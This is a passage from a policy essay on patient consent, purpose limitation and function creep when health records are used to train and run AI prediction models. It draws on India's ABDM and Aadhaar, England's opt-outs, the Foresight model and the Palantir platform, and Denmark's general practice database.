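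The Act handles bundled requests better. In one of its illustrations, a telemedicine app asks for permission to provide its service and to read the user's phone contacts. Even if the user agrees to both, her consent covers only the telemedicine, because the app doesn't need her contacts to provide it.

The Act also uses the term "consent manager" for a company that registers with the new Data Protection Board. The Act's rules require such a company to keep consent records for at least seven years and to avoid conflicts of interest with the organisations that want the data. The NHA operates ABDM's consent manager and also runs PM-JAY, which pays hospitals and checks their claims. A private company with both roles would probably struggle to register because of the conflict-of-interest rule.

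### The consent artefact, field by field

When Meena approves the Delhi hospital's request, ABDM's software records this in a consent artefact. ABDM's developer documentation sets out the artefact's fields.

| Field | In Meena's case |
|---|---|
| Patient | Her ABHA address, a username for sharing records |
| Requester | The doctor's name and registration number |
| Provider and user | The Lucknow laboratory and the Delhi hospital |
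| Purpose | A code and a short text, here care management |
| Record types | Diagnostic reports, and not prescriptions or discharge summaries |
| Care contexts | The particular laboratory visit |
| Date range | Records made between two dates |
| Access mode | View (the others are store, query and stream) |
| Frequency | How often the hospital may fetch the record |
| Erase date | When the hospital must delete its copy |
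| Signature | A digital signature that shows nobody has altered the artefact |

This is much more precise than a signature on an admission form. Meena can share one blood test and hide everything else, and the laboratory's computer can check the terms before it sends anything.

The purpose field is the weak one because none of ABDM's six codes is for training a model or computing a risk score. The codes are: care management, emergency access (known as "break the glass"), public health, healthcare payment, disease-specific research, and a request by the patient. A hospital could plausibly file a score under care management, and Meena would see the same words on her screen as she would for a doctor reading her result. The payment code doesn't distinguish an insurer checking one bill from an insurer keeping the diagnosis to estimate next year's costs. The requester could explain the use in the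 text beside the code, but nothing obliges them to mention a model there.

The other fields describe what the hospital promises to do. Once the laboratory has released the result, the hospital's software can copy a record it had permission only to view. The erase date applies to the record, with no mention of a score calculated from it.

### The argument for letting consent decide

The argument that consent should govern AI uses of health data has four premises:

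1. The person knows what the data is for.
2. The person can refuse without losing anything.
3. The person can withdraw later, and the use then stops.
4. The decision affects only the person who makes it.

If these four conditions hold, a patient's consent is enough to make the use legitimate, and a refusal is enough to prevent it. The choice is the patient's own because they know what they are agreeing to, can refuse freely and can withdraw later. Nobody else needs a say because only the patient is affected. Showing an old blood test to a new doctor meets all four conditions reasonably well, but prediction makes each of them harder to meet.

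### A purpose found after collection

Suppose the Delhi hospital obtains Meena's result to treat her, and two years later its analysts want to use it to train a model that predicts which patients will need dialysis. Nobody had thought of this use when she tapped "approve", so the policy requires the hospital to send her a new notice and get fresh consent (clauses 10.1 and 10.2). Clause 28.4 limits shared data to the purpose she agreed to. The hospital should no longer have the result anyway, since it had to delete its copy when the treatment ended.

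Hospitals that followed these rules strictly would have very few records to train on, which gives them a reason to ask for broader consent at the start. A form could ask patients to agree to "improving health services through technology". That wording would cover the dialysis model and almost anything else, so it is not specific enough.

Broad consent can work in other settings. UK Biobank recruited its volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and asked them to agree to health research in general. None of them could have agreed specifically to Delphi-2M, the disease-prediction model trained on their records, because it adapts a language model from 2019. But they had chosen to join a research project, and UK Biobank checks each application to use the data. Someone who comes to a clinic for insulin has not chosen to take part in research. Researchers also tested Delphi-2M on the records of 1.9 million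 Danes without asking them, because Danish law lets researchers use national registers without consent.

Indian law may partly follow Denmark's approach. The DPDP Act exempts processing for research or statistics if it meets the government's standards and nobody uses the data to make a decision about a particular person. Training an AI model could qualify, but scoring a patient in order to act on the score could not. The policy also lets data holders release de-identified, aggregated data for research without asking patients (clause 29).

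The purpose of training is hardest to state for a foundation model, because its developers build it for tasks that other people will choose later. The purpose of scoring is much easier to state. A patient can understand, and refuse, "We will estimate your risk of kidney failure and call you in if it is high." It is therefore better to ask for consent at the point of scoring, even where an earlier consent covered the training.

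### ABHA at the hospital counter

Clause 16.4, which keeps care open to people without an ABHA number, also protects anyone who declines data processing that their care doesn't need. The central government is meanwhile trying to enrol everybody. *ABHA ID sign-up sought for all patients* (Sharma, 2025) reported that the NHA had asked the National Medical Commission, which regulates medical education and practice, to direct medical colleges and hospitals to register all their patients, though hospitals could not deny treatment to anyone who refused. In September 2026 the health ministry held a day of discussions on digital health, and Hindustan Times' *Centre push for wider adoption of ABHA accounts* (2026) described the aim as "saturation".

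Patients can lose the right to refuse when this policy is applied at a registration desk. A notice published by Andaman Sheekha, a newspaper in the Andaman Islands, announced that outpatients at G.B. Pant Hospital would register "exclusively through the ABHA/Health ID", but also assured them that their records would be shared only with their consent. In Kerala, Thrissur Medical College began using ABHA IDs for every admitted patient on 10 November 2026, according to the Malayalam newspaper Madhyamam, which told patients in its headline to bring their Aadhaar cards. The IDs are made with an Aadhaar card and a linked mobile number. Tamil Nadu's government hospitals have also introduced Aadhaar-linked ABHA registration, and Deccan Chronicle's *ABHA Registration Adds To Dearth Of Doctors Crisis In Govt Hospitals* (2026) linked the rollout to complaints about a long-standing staff shortage.

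The most serious reports come from West Bengal, where Bartaman Patrika's *নির্দেশিকা শিকেয়, ‘আভা-আধার’ গেরোয় মুমূর্ষু রোগীরও প্রাণ সংশয়* (2026) reported in August that hospitals were not starting treatment until patients had an ABHA ID, against official guidelines. Its first example was a child of about three with a badly injured leg, at a hospital in Bidhannagar. The policy leaves consent for a child to the parents, who must prove the relationship. It is difficult to see how a parent in that position could freely refuse consent.

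Some hospitals insist on Aadhaar itself. Rampurhat Medical College has made it compulsory for outpatients, according to a July report in Bartaman Patrika. In September a hospital in Bongaon reportedly refused to admit a sick woman who had no Aadhaar card, and she died. Bartaman Patrika reported that she died on the way home, while Sangbad Pratidin's *আধার কার্ড না থাকায় ভর্তি নেয়নি হাসপাতাল!* (2026) reported that she died outside the hospital gate. The hospital demanded Aadhaar, not ABHA, but patients are unlikely to distinguish the two demands when a hospital uses Aadhaar to create the ABHA.

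These are newspaper accounts of particular hospitals, so they can't show how common the practice is. But they come from several states and one union territory within a few months, and the account totals are consistent with them. Bartaman Patrika's *আভা অ্যাকাউন্ট চালুতে দ্বিতীয় বাংলা* (2026) ranked West Bengal second among the states, with 90 million ABHA accounts, and also reported growing difficulties for patients. The state has roughly 100 million people. Even allowing for duplicate accounts, with enrolment this high it seems unlikely that a large share of patients had considered the scheme and could comfortably have declined it.

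Even where nobody turns them away, patients who refuse an ABHA account are at a disadvantage, because the QR check-in that shortens the queue requires one. Patients have used this check-in 5.4 million times at AIIMS New Delhi alone, according to *India Hits 25 Cr OPD Registrations via ABHA Scan Service*. A faster queue is a fair reason to join, but it becomes pressure when the ordinary queue takes most of a morning and waiting in it means losing a day's wages.

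CoWIN, the vaccination platform, raised the same problem less visibly. It opened health accounts only for people who showed Aadhaar rather than another accepted identity document, so people who chose a document were in effect choosing whether to have an account. Few people can have known that. Under the policy's tests, consent to an injection does not cover an account, and if someone challenged one of these accounts under the DPDP Act, the organisation relying on consent would have to prove that it had consent. The government may not need consent, since the Act gives the state other grounds for some processing.

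Fewer than half of the outpatients in the Ranchi survey by Sharan and colleagues had heard of ABHA, and the survey gives little sign of informed choice. It measured awareness rather than willingness, so it can't show how many people would refuse if someone explained the account properly. The government's announced totals cover accounts, records and facilities, but not refusals.

An account created under pressure does not by itself authorise anyone to read the patient's records. Creating the account number, linking a record and sharing it are separate steps, so a patient who had no choice about getting a number can still refuse a later request in the app. But the number lets someone match tables held by different organisations, and patients get it at the step that is hardest to refuse.

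### What people do when refusing is easy

Australia's experience shows how much the default affects participation. When My Health Record began in 2012, people had to sign up, and about six million had done so after six years. The government later decided to create a record for everyone who did not opt out. In a 2016 trial covering about a million people in two regions, 1.9% opted out. The national opt-out period opened in July 2018 amid heated public debate about police access, security and insurers, and the government extended it twice, to the end of January 2019. By then, about 2.5 million people, 9.9% of those eligible, had opted out.

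The opt-out rate was about five times higher in the national rollout than in the trial. News coverage probably accounts for most of that gap, so a low opt-out rate can mean that people are content or that they haven't heard about the system. The 90% who stayed in did not all agree to take part. Joining and leaving both took some effort, and most of the roughly three-quarters of Australians who had not joined when they had to sign up also did not opt out when they were included by default.

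Patients in England have two separate opt-outs. A Type 1 opt-out, registered with their family doctor, keeps identifiable records inside the practice except when other services need them for the patient's own care. The national data opt-out, introduced in 2018, restricts the use of confidential patient information for research and planning. In May 2021 NHS Digital, the health service's data agency, announced that it would collect family doctors' records from the whole country from 1 July, and gave patients until 23 June to object.

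More than a million people registered a national data opt-out in June 2021, over ten times as many as in May. Keeping records out of the new collection required a different form, the Type 1 opt-out. The government postponed the collection to September and then, in July, dropped the date. The national total passed three million that summer, a little over 5% of patients, and rose slightly over the next three years. Few of the people who opted out during the scare opted back in after the government dropped the plan.

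The national opt-out is also narrower than it sounds. It does not apply to data that the health service has anonymised or to disclosures that the law requires. A patient who has opted out can therefore still appear in a dataset used to develop a model. (The European Union's new health data law also gives people a right to opt out of secondary use, with exceptions of its own.)

India gives people a formal right to leave. Under clause 16.2, a person can delete their health ID and have organisations de-link the records attached to it. Clause 15.8 allows the mission to offer temporary deactivation, which counts as revoking consent while it lasts. Unlike Australia and England, India has not set a fixed period in which officials ask the whole population about a particular use, or published a count of the people who declined.

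### Withdrawing after a model has been trained

Withdrawing consent works well for records. If Meena revokes her consent, the consent manager must notify the hospital (clause 11.3), and she can ask the hospital to erase data it no longer needs. Under the DPDP Act, an organisation must also stop processing her data within a reasonable time, but withdrawal does not make earlier processing unlawful.

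Suppose the hospital trained its dialysis model in March and Meena withdraws consent in June. The hospital can delete her row from the training table, but the model's parameters will still reflect it. Running the model may therefore count as processing her data, depending on whether the parameters reveal anything about her. Neither the policy nor the Act addresses this question directly. On the natural reading, the hospital deletes the row and keeps using the model.

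It could retrain the model without her, though doing so for every withdrawal would take a lot of computing. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2021) proposes a method that takes less. Developers divide the training records into separate groups, called shards, train a small model on each, and combine the models' answers. When someone withdraws, the developers retrain only the model that used that person's shard. With 400,000 records in 20 shards, one withdrawal means retraining on about 20,000 records.

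The saving shrinks when many people withdraw at once. If *r* people chosen at random withdraw from a model with *S* shards, the expected number of shards that need retraining is

*S*(1 − (1 − 1/*S*)^*r*).

With 20 shards and 30 withdrawals, developers have to retrain about 16 of the shards, which is most of the work. Smaller shards would help, but each small model sees fewer patients and learns less, especially about rare diseases. In India, where a single hospital chain might receive thousands of withdrawals after a leak, developers would do better to process requests in batches, for example by retraining every few months on the records of people who still agree.

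Even perfect unlearning would give Meena very little. Removing one person's data from 400,000 barely changes the model, so it would give her almost the same score as before. The benefit to her is mostly respect for her decision, along with some protection against leaks. If she objects to the hospital scoring her, withdrawal suits her much better, because the hospital can stop running the model on her record the same day.

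Old scores are harder to deal with. Under clause 14.2, an organisation that accepts a request for erasure must take steps to notify others to whom it has disclosed the data. This would cover a score passed to another hospital, provided both hospitals treat the score as her personal data and have a record of the transfer. Ministers in England faced a similar gap in 2021, when a patient who objected late would, under the original plan, have stopped only future collection from the family doctor. When the government shelved the plan, it promised not to restart until NHS Digital could also delete records already collected from people who opted out afterwards.

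### Scoring a person who refused

Meena's brother Arun has refused an ABHA account, and none of his records has gone into any model. A model trained on data from people who agreed learns to estimate *P*(ill | *x*), the probability of illness given facts *x* such as age, sex, medicines and past diagnoses. Arun's refusal removes one row from the training data and leaves the model practically unchanged. Anyone who knows these facts about Arun can still use the model to estimate his probability of illness.

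The facts do not have to come from Arun's medical record. Suppose 2% of the population will develop an illness within five years, but 6% of people over 60 who take a certain blood pressure tablet will. An organisation that learns Arun's age and prescription from an application form can estimate his risk at three times the average, even though he never shared his medical record.

His refusal can even count as evidence against him. Suppose 15% of the people who will fall ill refuse to share records, because some already have symptoms they would rather hide, and only 5% of everyone else refuses. The chance that a person who refused will fall ill is then

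(0.02 × 0.15) / (0.02 × 0.15 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 5.8%,

nearly three times the average. Healthy people who notice this have a reason to share their records and prove that they are low-risk, which leaves a sicker group among those who still refuse. Peppet (2011), in *Unraveling Privacy*, described how this process can wear privacy away without anybody being forced to disclose anything.

Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run around Anonymity and Consent*, described a "tyranny of the minority", in which a fairly small number of people who disclose enough about themselves allow others to infer the same things about everyone who resembles them. Delphi-2M, which scored Danes using patterns from British volunteers' records, is an example on a national scale.

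Refusing consent can also affect other people. If many people in one district refuse, a model trained on everyone else may predict badly for that district, including for the neighbours who agreed. The choice about training is therefore never entirely private, whether people agree or refuse.

Calculating Arun's score means processing facts about him, so an ABDM participant would need his permission under clause 9.1, even though it never needed his permission to train the model. Outside ABDM, the DPDP Act would normally require consent or another lawful ground. But Arun may have to agree to get something he needs, most obviously when an insurer makes consent a condition of the policy.

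### Consent or collective rules

Defenders of consent start from dignity. In *Puttaswamy v Union of India* (2017), India's Supreme Court recognised privacy as a fundamental right grounded in dignity and autonomy. On this view, people have a claim to decide who learns about their illnesses even if disclosure would do them no harm. *In Defence of Informed Consent for Health Record Research* (Ploug, 2020) rejects three common reasons for dropping consent: that sharing records is an easy way to save others, that it harms nobody, and that asking for consent skews the data. *The Right to Refuse Diagnostics and Treatment Planning by Artificial Intelligence* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) goes further and argues that patients should be able to refuse AI in their own care, partly because they can reasonably worry about what these systems will do to society, which makes refusal partly a political act.

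Consent also gives patients some bargaining power, because an organisation that has to ask must explain itself and offer something in return. NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy institute, relied on a version of this argument in *Data Empowerment and Protection Architecture* (2020), which presented consent as a means for Indians to use their own data to get loans and better care. One patient has almost no leverage over a hospital, but the English episode showed that a million people refusing in one month had a great deal, and they could do so only because each had a right to opt out.

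The audit trail is a more modest benefit but perhaps the most reliable one. Clause 14.1 entitles a person to see in one place every organisation that has received their data, and holders must keep records of consent that allow a later audit (clause 28.3). *Dynamic Consent* (Kaye, Whitley and colleagues, 2015) proposed an interface through which research participants could follow the use of their data and change their choices over time. ABDM already has most of what such an interface needs. Even if a patient approves every request without reading it, the system logs the approvals, and an investigator can use the log to find an organisation that used data without permission.

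Critics reply that consent makes individuals responsible for something no individual can control. Solove (2013), in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma*, argued that there are too many organisations for anyone to assess, and that harm often comes from combining pieces of data that each seemed harmless when the person agreed to share them. Matthan (2017), in *Beyond Consent*, drew a similar conclusion for India and proposed making organisations accountable for harm whether or not the person had agreed. This approach is attractive for risk scores because an auditor can check a model's calibration, while Meena can't do that on her phone.

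Others emphasise what people owe one another. Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the Ethical Use of Health Data for the Benefit of Society*, appealed to a duty of easy rescue, which requires people to help others when the burden on them is small and the benefit is large. They argued that this duty can justify research on health records without specific consent, given proper safeguards. Viljoen (2021), in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance*, argued instead that individual control cannot represent everyone with a stake, because data about one person is valuable mainly for what it reveals about others. She concluded that public institutions should decide which uses are acceptable.

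Viljoen's argument seems right about training. One person's consent or refusal barely changes the model, and everyone the model scores has an interest in how it was built. The easy rescue argument is weaker because it assumes that the burden on each person stays small. That is plausible when researchers use the data to find a treatment, but it fails if an insurer later uses the finished model to refuse cover to the people whose records built it. The argument can justify dispensing with consent only if there is an enforceable ban on such uses.

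Collective rules also need trustworthy people to make them. Officials cite "public benefit" as the reason for enrolling every patient in ABDM, and some hospitals seem to have taken it as permission to ignore clause 16.4. The right to refuse gives patients some protection against bad collective decisions, so it is worth keeping, especially for the release of identified records and for scoring. ABDM could easily strengthen this right by adding separate purpose codes for training and scoring, so that Meena could send the doctor her blood test without letting the model use it.

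## Function creep: when a new use breaks the original purpose

When Meena approves a request for her blood test, she relies on the hospital to use it only for the purpose shown on her screen. Organisations usually move away from a stated purpose gradually. They add a use close to the original, then another close to that, until the system does things that few people would have accepted at the start. Critics call this function creep.

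### Koops's definition

Hundreds of publications a year used the term "function creep" before *The concept of function creep* (Koops, 2021) defined it as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in the proper activity of a system that processes data. A system's proper activity is what people accept it is for, which may be much less than it can technically do. A change is transformative when it alters the kind of thing the system does, and imperceptible when each step looks like such a small extension of the last that nobody stops to argue about it. Koops adds that people who call a change "function creep" are arguing that it was really a break, even though it looked gradual, and asking for the debate that should have come first.

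It is hard to measure how noticeable a change was, but usually possible to find out whether anyone decided to make it. For judging real systems, function creep therefore means that a system's use spreads beyond its accepted purposes without a new decision that the added use is acceptable.

Many new uses of old data are proper. An organisation can ask for fresh consent, rely on a law that authorises the use, or, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, show that the new purpose is compatible with the old one. In *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR*, Funta and Kohlenz (2026) first ask whether the purpose has changed and then, if it has, whether the new use is compatible with the original purpose. Under Article 6(4), organisations must consider the link between the purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the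 data, the consequences for people, and safeguards such as encryption. A hospital that rechecks old blood results to find a faulty machine would easily pass this test.

Organisations usually authorise function creep, unlike a breach, in which somebody takes or uses data without permission, as when a clerk looks up a neighbour's record. The analysts have valid passwords, their manager has approved the project, and a security audit finds nothing wrong. Function creep can also be lawful if the original purpose was worded broadly enough.

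### A test for new uses

Four questions separate function creep from ordinary reuse.

| Question | Where to look | Answer that suggests creep |
|---|---|---|
| What did the organisation promise? | Notices, consent forms, agreements, the law behind the system | The new use would have surprised someone who read them |
| Who decided on the change? | Minutes, approvals, legislation | Staff or partners stretched an old approval |
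| Could the people affected contest it? | Publication in advance, opt-outs, courts | They found out afterwards or had no way to object |
| Do the consequences differ in kind? | What can now happen to a person because of the data | A record made for care can now cost them money, a service or their liberty |

Whether function creep has happened depends on what was promised about the data's use and how the new use was decided. If a legislature openly debates a new use and approves it, the result may be bad policy, but it isn't function creep. How much respect the decision deserves depends on whether people had a chance to contest it, and how serious the matter is depends on the consequences. The kind of consequences changed when Singapore's police used Covid-19 contact-tracing data in a murder investigation, and when England's health service sold hospital records to actuaries.

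Kornweitz argues in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that function creep is normal and that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed. In this view, people who treat each new use as an exception overestimate how much designers control these systems. Kornweitz also points out that repurposing can help people. For example, Obermeyer and his colleagues used a hospital's risk scores in a way their makers had not intended, and so discovered that the scores understated Black patients' needs.

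Both points are fair arguments against banning new uses, but they don't rule out requiring a decision on each one. A hospital can approve an outside audit of its software in an afternoon. If repurposing is routine, questions about new uses should be routine too. Koops proposes a similar remedy, with regular reviews of what a system does and a public justification whenever that changes.

### Why AI strains purpose limits

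Health systems often collect data for broad purposes such as "research" or "planning". The GDPR presumes that scientific research and statistics are compatible with whatever purpose the data originally had, if the researchers apply safeguards. This worked tolerably when a study had a protocol that named a disease and ended with a paper. Training a general model also counts as research, but it produces a tool that other people can apply to tasks nobody has listed. ABDM's "public health" purpose code is equally broad.

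Funta and Kohlenz doubt that "machine learning" is specific enough to be a purpose. They treat training, validating and applying a model as separate stages, each of which may change the purpose. Their examples are from retail, such as a shop that collects addresses to deliver parcels and later trains a recommendation system on them. By the same reasoning, a hospital's permission to train a model on Meena's result would not settle whether it may use the model to score her.

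Prediction also removes a practical brake. An organisation that wanted a new use once had to ask somebody for new data, and the request gave that person a chance to refuse. Delphi-2M, the disease-prediction model trained on British volunteers, estimates a rate for more than a thousand diseases each time it runs. A hospital with permission to predict kidney failure would have a dementia estimate from the same run, with no new data collected, linked or transferred. The new use begins when somebody reads a different column of the output. Approvals therefore need to list the outcomes that staff may look at, as well as the data they may feed in. (India's health AI strategy, SAHI, would classify a system partly by its clinical use, so a new prediction ought to mean a new classification.)

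A trained model can also be used outside the organisation that built it. *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI* (Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, 2024) describes a hypothetical university hospital where psychiatric patients volunteer voice recordings. Researchers use them to train a model that detects depression and anxiety from speech, and an insurer later obtains the model and runs it on calls to its hotline. If the model's parameters reveal nothing about the volunteers, European data protection law does not restrict the transfer. The law does cover scoring callers, but insurance applicants who withhold consent are usually turned down.

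Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose allowing people to train, use and pass on a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. Anyone training a model would have to prove what those purposes were, even if the data is anonymous, and developers of models with dangerous secondary uses would have to register with a supervisory authority. They answer the objection that purpose limits stifle discovery by arguing that their rule protects research, since volunteers have more reason to take part if no insurer can get the model.

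The proposal would stop the insurer, but it would do less to prevent bad uses within the same broad purpose. For example, the American software that ranked patients by predicted cost was used to choose people for extra care, which fit its stated purpose of "medical care."

### Aadhaar: from welfare to phones and bank accounts

The Indian government began building Aadhaar in 2009 and presented it mainly as a way to get subsidies to the right people. The full title of the 2016 Aadhaar Act still referred to the targeted delivery of subsidies, benefits and services. But section 57 let the state, companies and individuals use Aadhaar numbers to establish someone's identity for any purpose under a law or a contract. In 2017 the telecoms department told phone companies to re-verify their customers with Aadhaar, and new money-laundering rules required it for bank accounts. The Quint traced the messages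 urging Indians to link their accounts, phones and mobile wallets to section 57.

The extension did help some people. A labourer without a passport or an electricity bill could prove his identity with a fingerprint and open a bank account the same day. The government also argued that linking would make it harder to launder money or use SIM cards in false names.

On 26 September 2018 the Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar by four to one but restricted its uses. The state could still require it for welfare benefits and income tax. LiveLaw's *Sections 33(2),47 & 57 Of Aadhaar Act Struck Down* reported that the state could not require it for bank accounts or phone connections. The majority also struck out the part of section 57 that let companies use Aadhaar under a contract. According to Founding Fuel, the court reasoned that a contract could not make up for the absence of a law, that the section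 set no limit on purpose, and that companies could have exploited for profit a service the state had built to deliver benefits to the poor.

When Parliament passed section 57, it approved use for "any purpose" without deciding on any particular one. Departments and companies made those decisions later, and the people affected could contest them only in court. The first petition dated from 2012. By the time the judges ruled six years later, the government had enrolled more than a billion people (Laursen, 2018, *India's Biometric ID System Registered 1 Billion People*).

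The ruling was weaker on data that companies already held. According to Global Voices (2018), it did not punish firms for collecting data without legal authority. Experts in Firstpost's *SC strikes down section 57 of Aadhaar Act* (2018) expected that auditing and erasing this data would be a huge task.

Supporters of private use also relied on the Supreme Court's ruling. *Why the SC ruling on 'Private Players' use of Aadhaar*, published by the software industry think tank iSPIRT, cited paragraph 367, where the majority saw no obvious problem with a person voluntarily offering Aadhaar as proof of identity. In 2019 Parliament let banks and phone companies verify customers who choose to use Aadhaar, and in January 2025 the government issued rules that let other private bodies apply to use it.

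The 2019 law is a new decision by people entitled to make it, so by the test it isn't function creep. But its protection for people who refuse depends on Aadhaar being voluntary, and some hospitals have turned away patients without it, which suggests that voluntary status can mean little in practice.

### Denmark's general practice database

The Danish General Practice Database (DAMD) began as a tool for family doctors to check the quality of their own work. Statens Serum Institut (2014), a Danish government health institute, published a history of the database's approvals. In February 2007, the doctors' professional college asked the health authority to approve a database for diabetes patients, and perhaps a few small projects such as audits. In its application, the college mentioned adding other conditions later, such as chronic lung disease, and eventually covering the whole specialty.

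Danish law lets doctors send identifiable records to an approved quality database without asking their patients. Officials approved one such database, DAMD, for a few chronic diseases, but the software in doctors' surgeries collected diagnoses of every kind. Patients might have expected officials to count diabetes check-ups, but they had less reason to expect a central list of everything their doctor had diagnosed, including psychiatric illness.

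Wadmann and Hoeyer (2018) report that colleagues in the profession celebrated the database as one of the greatest achievements in the history of quality improvement in Danish general practice, and that the controversy surprised its developers. After intense media coverage and a debate in parliament, the authorities abolished the database in 2014 and suspended the flow of data.

DAMD's developers announced their ambitions in the 2007 application, then acted as if that gave them permission to carry them out. Nobody with the power to widen the approval had done so, and the patients, whose consent the approval replaced, were not involved. Science|Business' *OECD urges Denmark to get its primary care database back online* (2017) called the legal problem a technicality. It seems more serious, because only the approval allowed doctors to share the records without asking patients.

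Denmark then had to decide what to do with seven years of data. Those who wanted to keep it said that deletion would wreck expensive research projects and doctoral theses. They blamed parliament for forgetting to provide a legal basis in 2006, although the doctors' association had pointed out the gap. EDRi, a network of European digital rights groups, objected to a plan to archive the data because government reports had already documented the illegal collection. The archive would also have been closed for 120 years, so nobody could have used it as evidence. Denmark eventually deleted the data.

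Losing the database harmed patients. By 2017 the OECD was urging Denmark to restore it, having once regarded the country as a leader in using family doctors' records to improve care. That October, parliament was negotiating a restart with advice from doctors' and patients' groups, beginning with diabetes and chronic lung disease. The 2007 application had begun with roughly the same diseases, but this time parliament and patients were involved in the decision.

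### Foresight: a general model from Covid-19 records

In 2020 England's health service began copying coded records from family doctors into a national dataset, for Covid-19 purposes only. A consortium of universities, led by the research institute Health Data Research UK, got access to study how the virus affected heart disease and other conditions. Under the access agreement, researchers at University College London and King's College London trained an AI model called Foresight.

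Like Delphi-2M, Foresight predicts the next event in a patient's history, but it was trained on data from far more people. According to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*, the training data covered about 57 million people and more than 10 billion events of over 40,000 types, from November 2018 to December 2023. The model and the data stayed inside NHS England's secure computer system. Amazon Web Services and Databricks supplied computing power but had no access to either.

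After the researchers announced Foresight in May 2025, the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners said they had not known that anyone was training AI on the pandemic records. Pulse's *NHS England pauses 'ground-breaking' AI project following GP data concerns* reported that their joint committee asked NHS England to stop and to refer itself to the Information Commissioner, the UK's data protection regulator. NHS England paused the project and asked its own data protection officer to review it. In mid-July its website still listed Foresight as paused.

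There is a good case for training the model on a national dataset, because smaller ones contain too few patients with rare diseases and too few people from minority groups for a model to learn much about them. The researchers also presented the work as Covid-related, on the grounds that the model would help planners predict health after the pandemic. However, *Health data research in an AI-enabled world* (2026), by the medical privacy campaign group medConfidential, argues that the project's own preprint contains no evidence of success.

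The promise was limited to COVID-19 research, but NHS England's page lists "expand use cases beyond COVID-19-related research" among the team's future aims. A model of 40,000 kinds of event is also hard to describe as a study of one virus. On 12 June 2025, NHS England's data advisers applied this limit strictly to eight other projects under the same agreement. NHS England's *Advisory Group for Data (AGD)* (2025) records that they backed four and declined to back the other four, mostly because COVID-19 was not central enough. (medConfidential, in its complaint to the regulator, says they rejected a majority.) The advisers also asked whether any of the eight would use AI, and advised the universities to find out what people do with the outputs of trained models after a project ends.

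Foresight fails the test most clearly on how the decision was made. medConfidential's complaint, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), describes how Health Data Research UK's own board approved new projects under the 2020 agreement. medConfidential found no mention of Foresight in the minutes of the advisers or of the doctors' panel meant to review uses of family doctors' data. This process suited an emergency, when researchers needed answers within days, but the board was still using it long afterwards. NHS England (2025) told the group's meeting on 5 June that it had already barred new projects under the agreement.

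Patients could do little to keep their records out of Foresight's training data. The pandemic rules set aside the national data opt-out, so the records of people who had used it could still be included unless they had also registered a Type 1 opt-out with their doctor. This has had little effect on patients so far because nobody has used Foresight to make decisions about them.

OpenSAFELY also began as a platform for Covid-19 research on family doctors' records. In 2025 NHS England approved its extension to other diseases and wrote to practices about it in advance, and the doctors' representatives supported the change. The profession that had stopped Foresight accepted this wider use of similar records because it had been part of the decision. Doctors have this bargaining power because the law makes each practice responsible for the records it holds. Ali (2026), a trainee family doctor, warns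 in *Data sovereignty and stewardship* of a proposal to move control of the records from clinicians to politicians. If that happens, doctors will have much less power to stop another project like Foresight.

### England's Federated Data Platform

In November 2023 NHS England hired a group led by the American data company Palantir to build the Federated Data Platform, under a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years. The platform connects information that hospitals hold in separate systems. It had five broad purposes from the start: reducing waiting lists, coordinating care, vaccination, managing supplies, and "population health" (using data to understand and plan for the needs of whole groups). NHS England adds tools, which it calls products, one at a time.

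Most of the tools help hospitals with tasks they already did, such as filling operating lists and discharging patients. Digital Journal's *UK fears grow over AI giant Palantir's health service deal* (2026) describes the aims as better coordination and more efficient use of appointments. The evidence of success is disputed. Koopman (2026), in *NHS data counters claims that £330m Palantir deal has led to "no improvement"*, reported NHS figures showing that a hospital tool cut delays by as much as 28%. That is the best result, not the average, but even a much smaller reduction would matter to patients stuck on a ward.

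NHS England also uses a national store to collect data, including identifiable data, from other organisations. In its *Response to the National Data Guardian's request for clarification*, it told the Guardian, an independent adviser on patient confidentiality, that the store makes existing collections more efficient and holds only a few datasets. On this account, the purpose stays the same and only the collection route changes. But a single route makes it easier to add more collections, and a new model can use any data already in the store.

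The platform is therefore harder to judge than the other three cases. Its five purposes, chosen in advance, are so broad that they could cover almost any prediction about patients, so new products will rarely break the promise as written. NHS England decides on new products itself, with advice from a governance group. Three Palantir employees attended the group's July 2025 meeting and, judging by the job titles in NHS England's *FDP Data Governance Group* (2025), nobody there represented patients. A supplier's engineers can usefully explain what a product does, but their company benefits when the platform grows.

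Outsiders have struggled to contest decisions they can't see clearly. medConfidential complained in 2025 that NHS England had not published the platform's privacy assessments as promised. *NHS England admits it hid Palantir's access to patient data* (Stan, 2026) reports that NHS England admitted in July 2026 that its paperwork had not disclosed that Palantir staff could see identifiable patient data. A separate group with more outsiders met in June 2026, bringing together the platform's managers, the doctors' union, the data protection regulator and patient organisations (NHS England, *Data Transformation Check and Challenge Group*, 2026).

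Some patients have responded by opting out, the only means they have. *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that about 60,000 more people had done so in four months. This adds roughly 2% to the three million or more who had already opted out, and is far below the million who opted out in June 2021. Opting out is also a poor protest, because it removes patients' records from medical research without changing the platform's role in their own care.

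So far, no publicly known use of the platform has consequences clearly different in kind from those of ordinary hospital administration. That would change if NHS England let another department or an insurer use its predictions about individuals, and the contract's broad purposes would do little to stop a product that could be described as population health. Marcus (2026) asks the right question in the title of *Will replacing Palantir solve the NHS's fragmented governance problem?* A new supplier would change which company's engineers can see the data, but NHS England would still decide how its platform is used.

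## Anonymised data, secure environments and trained models

Foresight's developers used records without names, inside a secure computer system. Organisations that use health data without asking patients usually rely on one or both of these protections. They make it harder for a stranger to read someone's medical history, but do much less to control how people later use a model trained on the data.

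### De-identified, anonymised and aggregated data

The National Digital Health Mission's policy distinguishes de-identified data from anonymised data. An organisation de-identifies data when it removes or masks identifiers such as names, or replaces them with a code that is unique to each patient but does not directly identify anyone "on its own" (clause 4(j)). The standard for anonymised data is stricter, because the change must be irreversible and nobody may be able to identify the patient by any means reasonably likely to be used (clause 4(a)).

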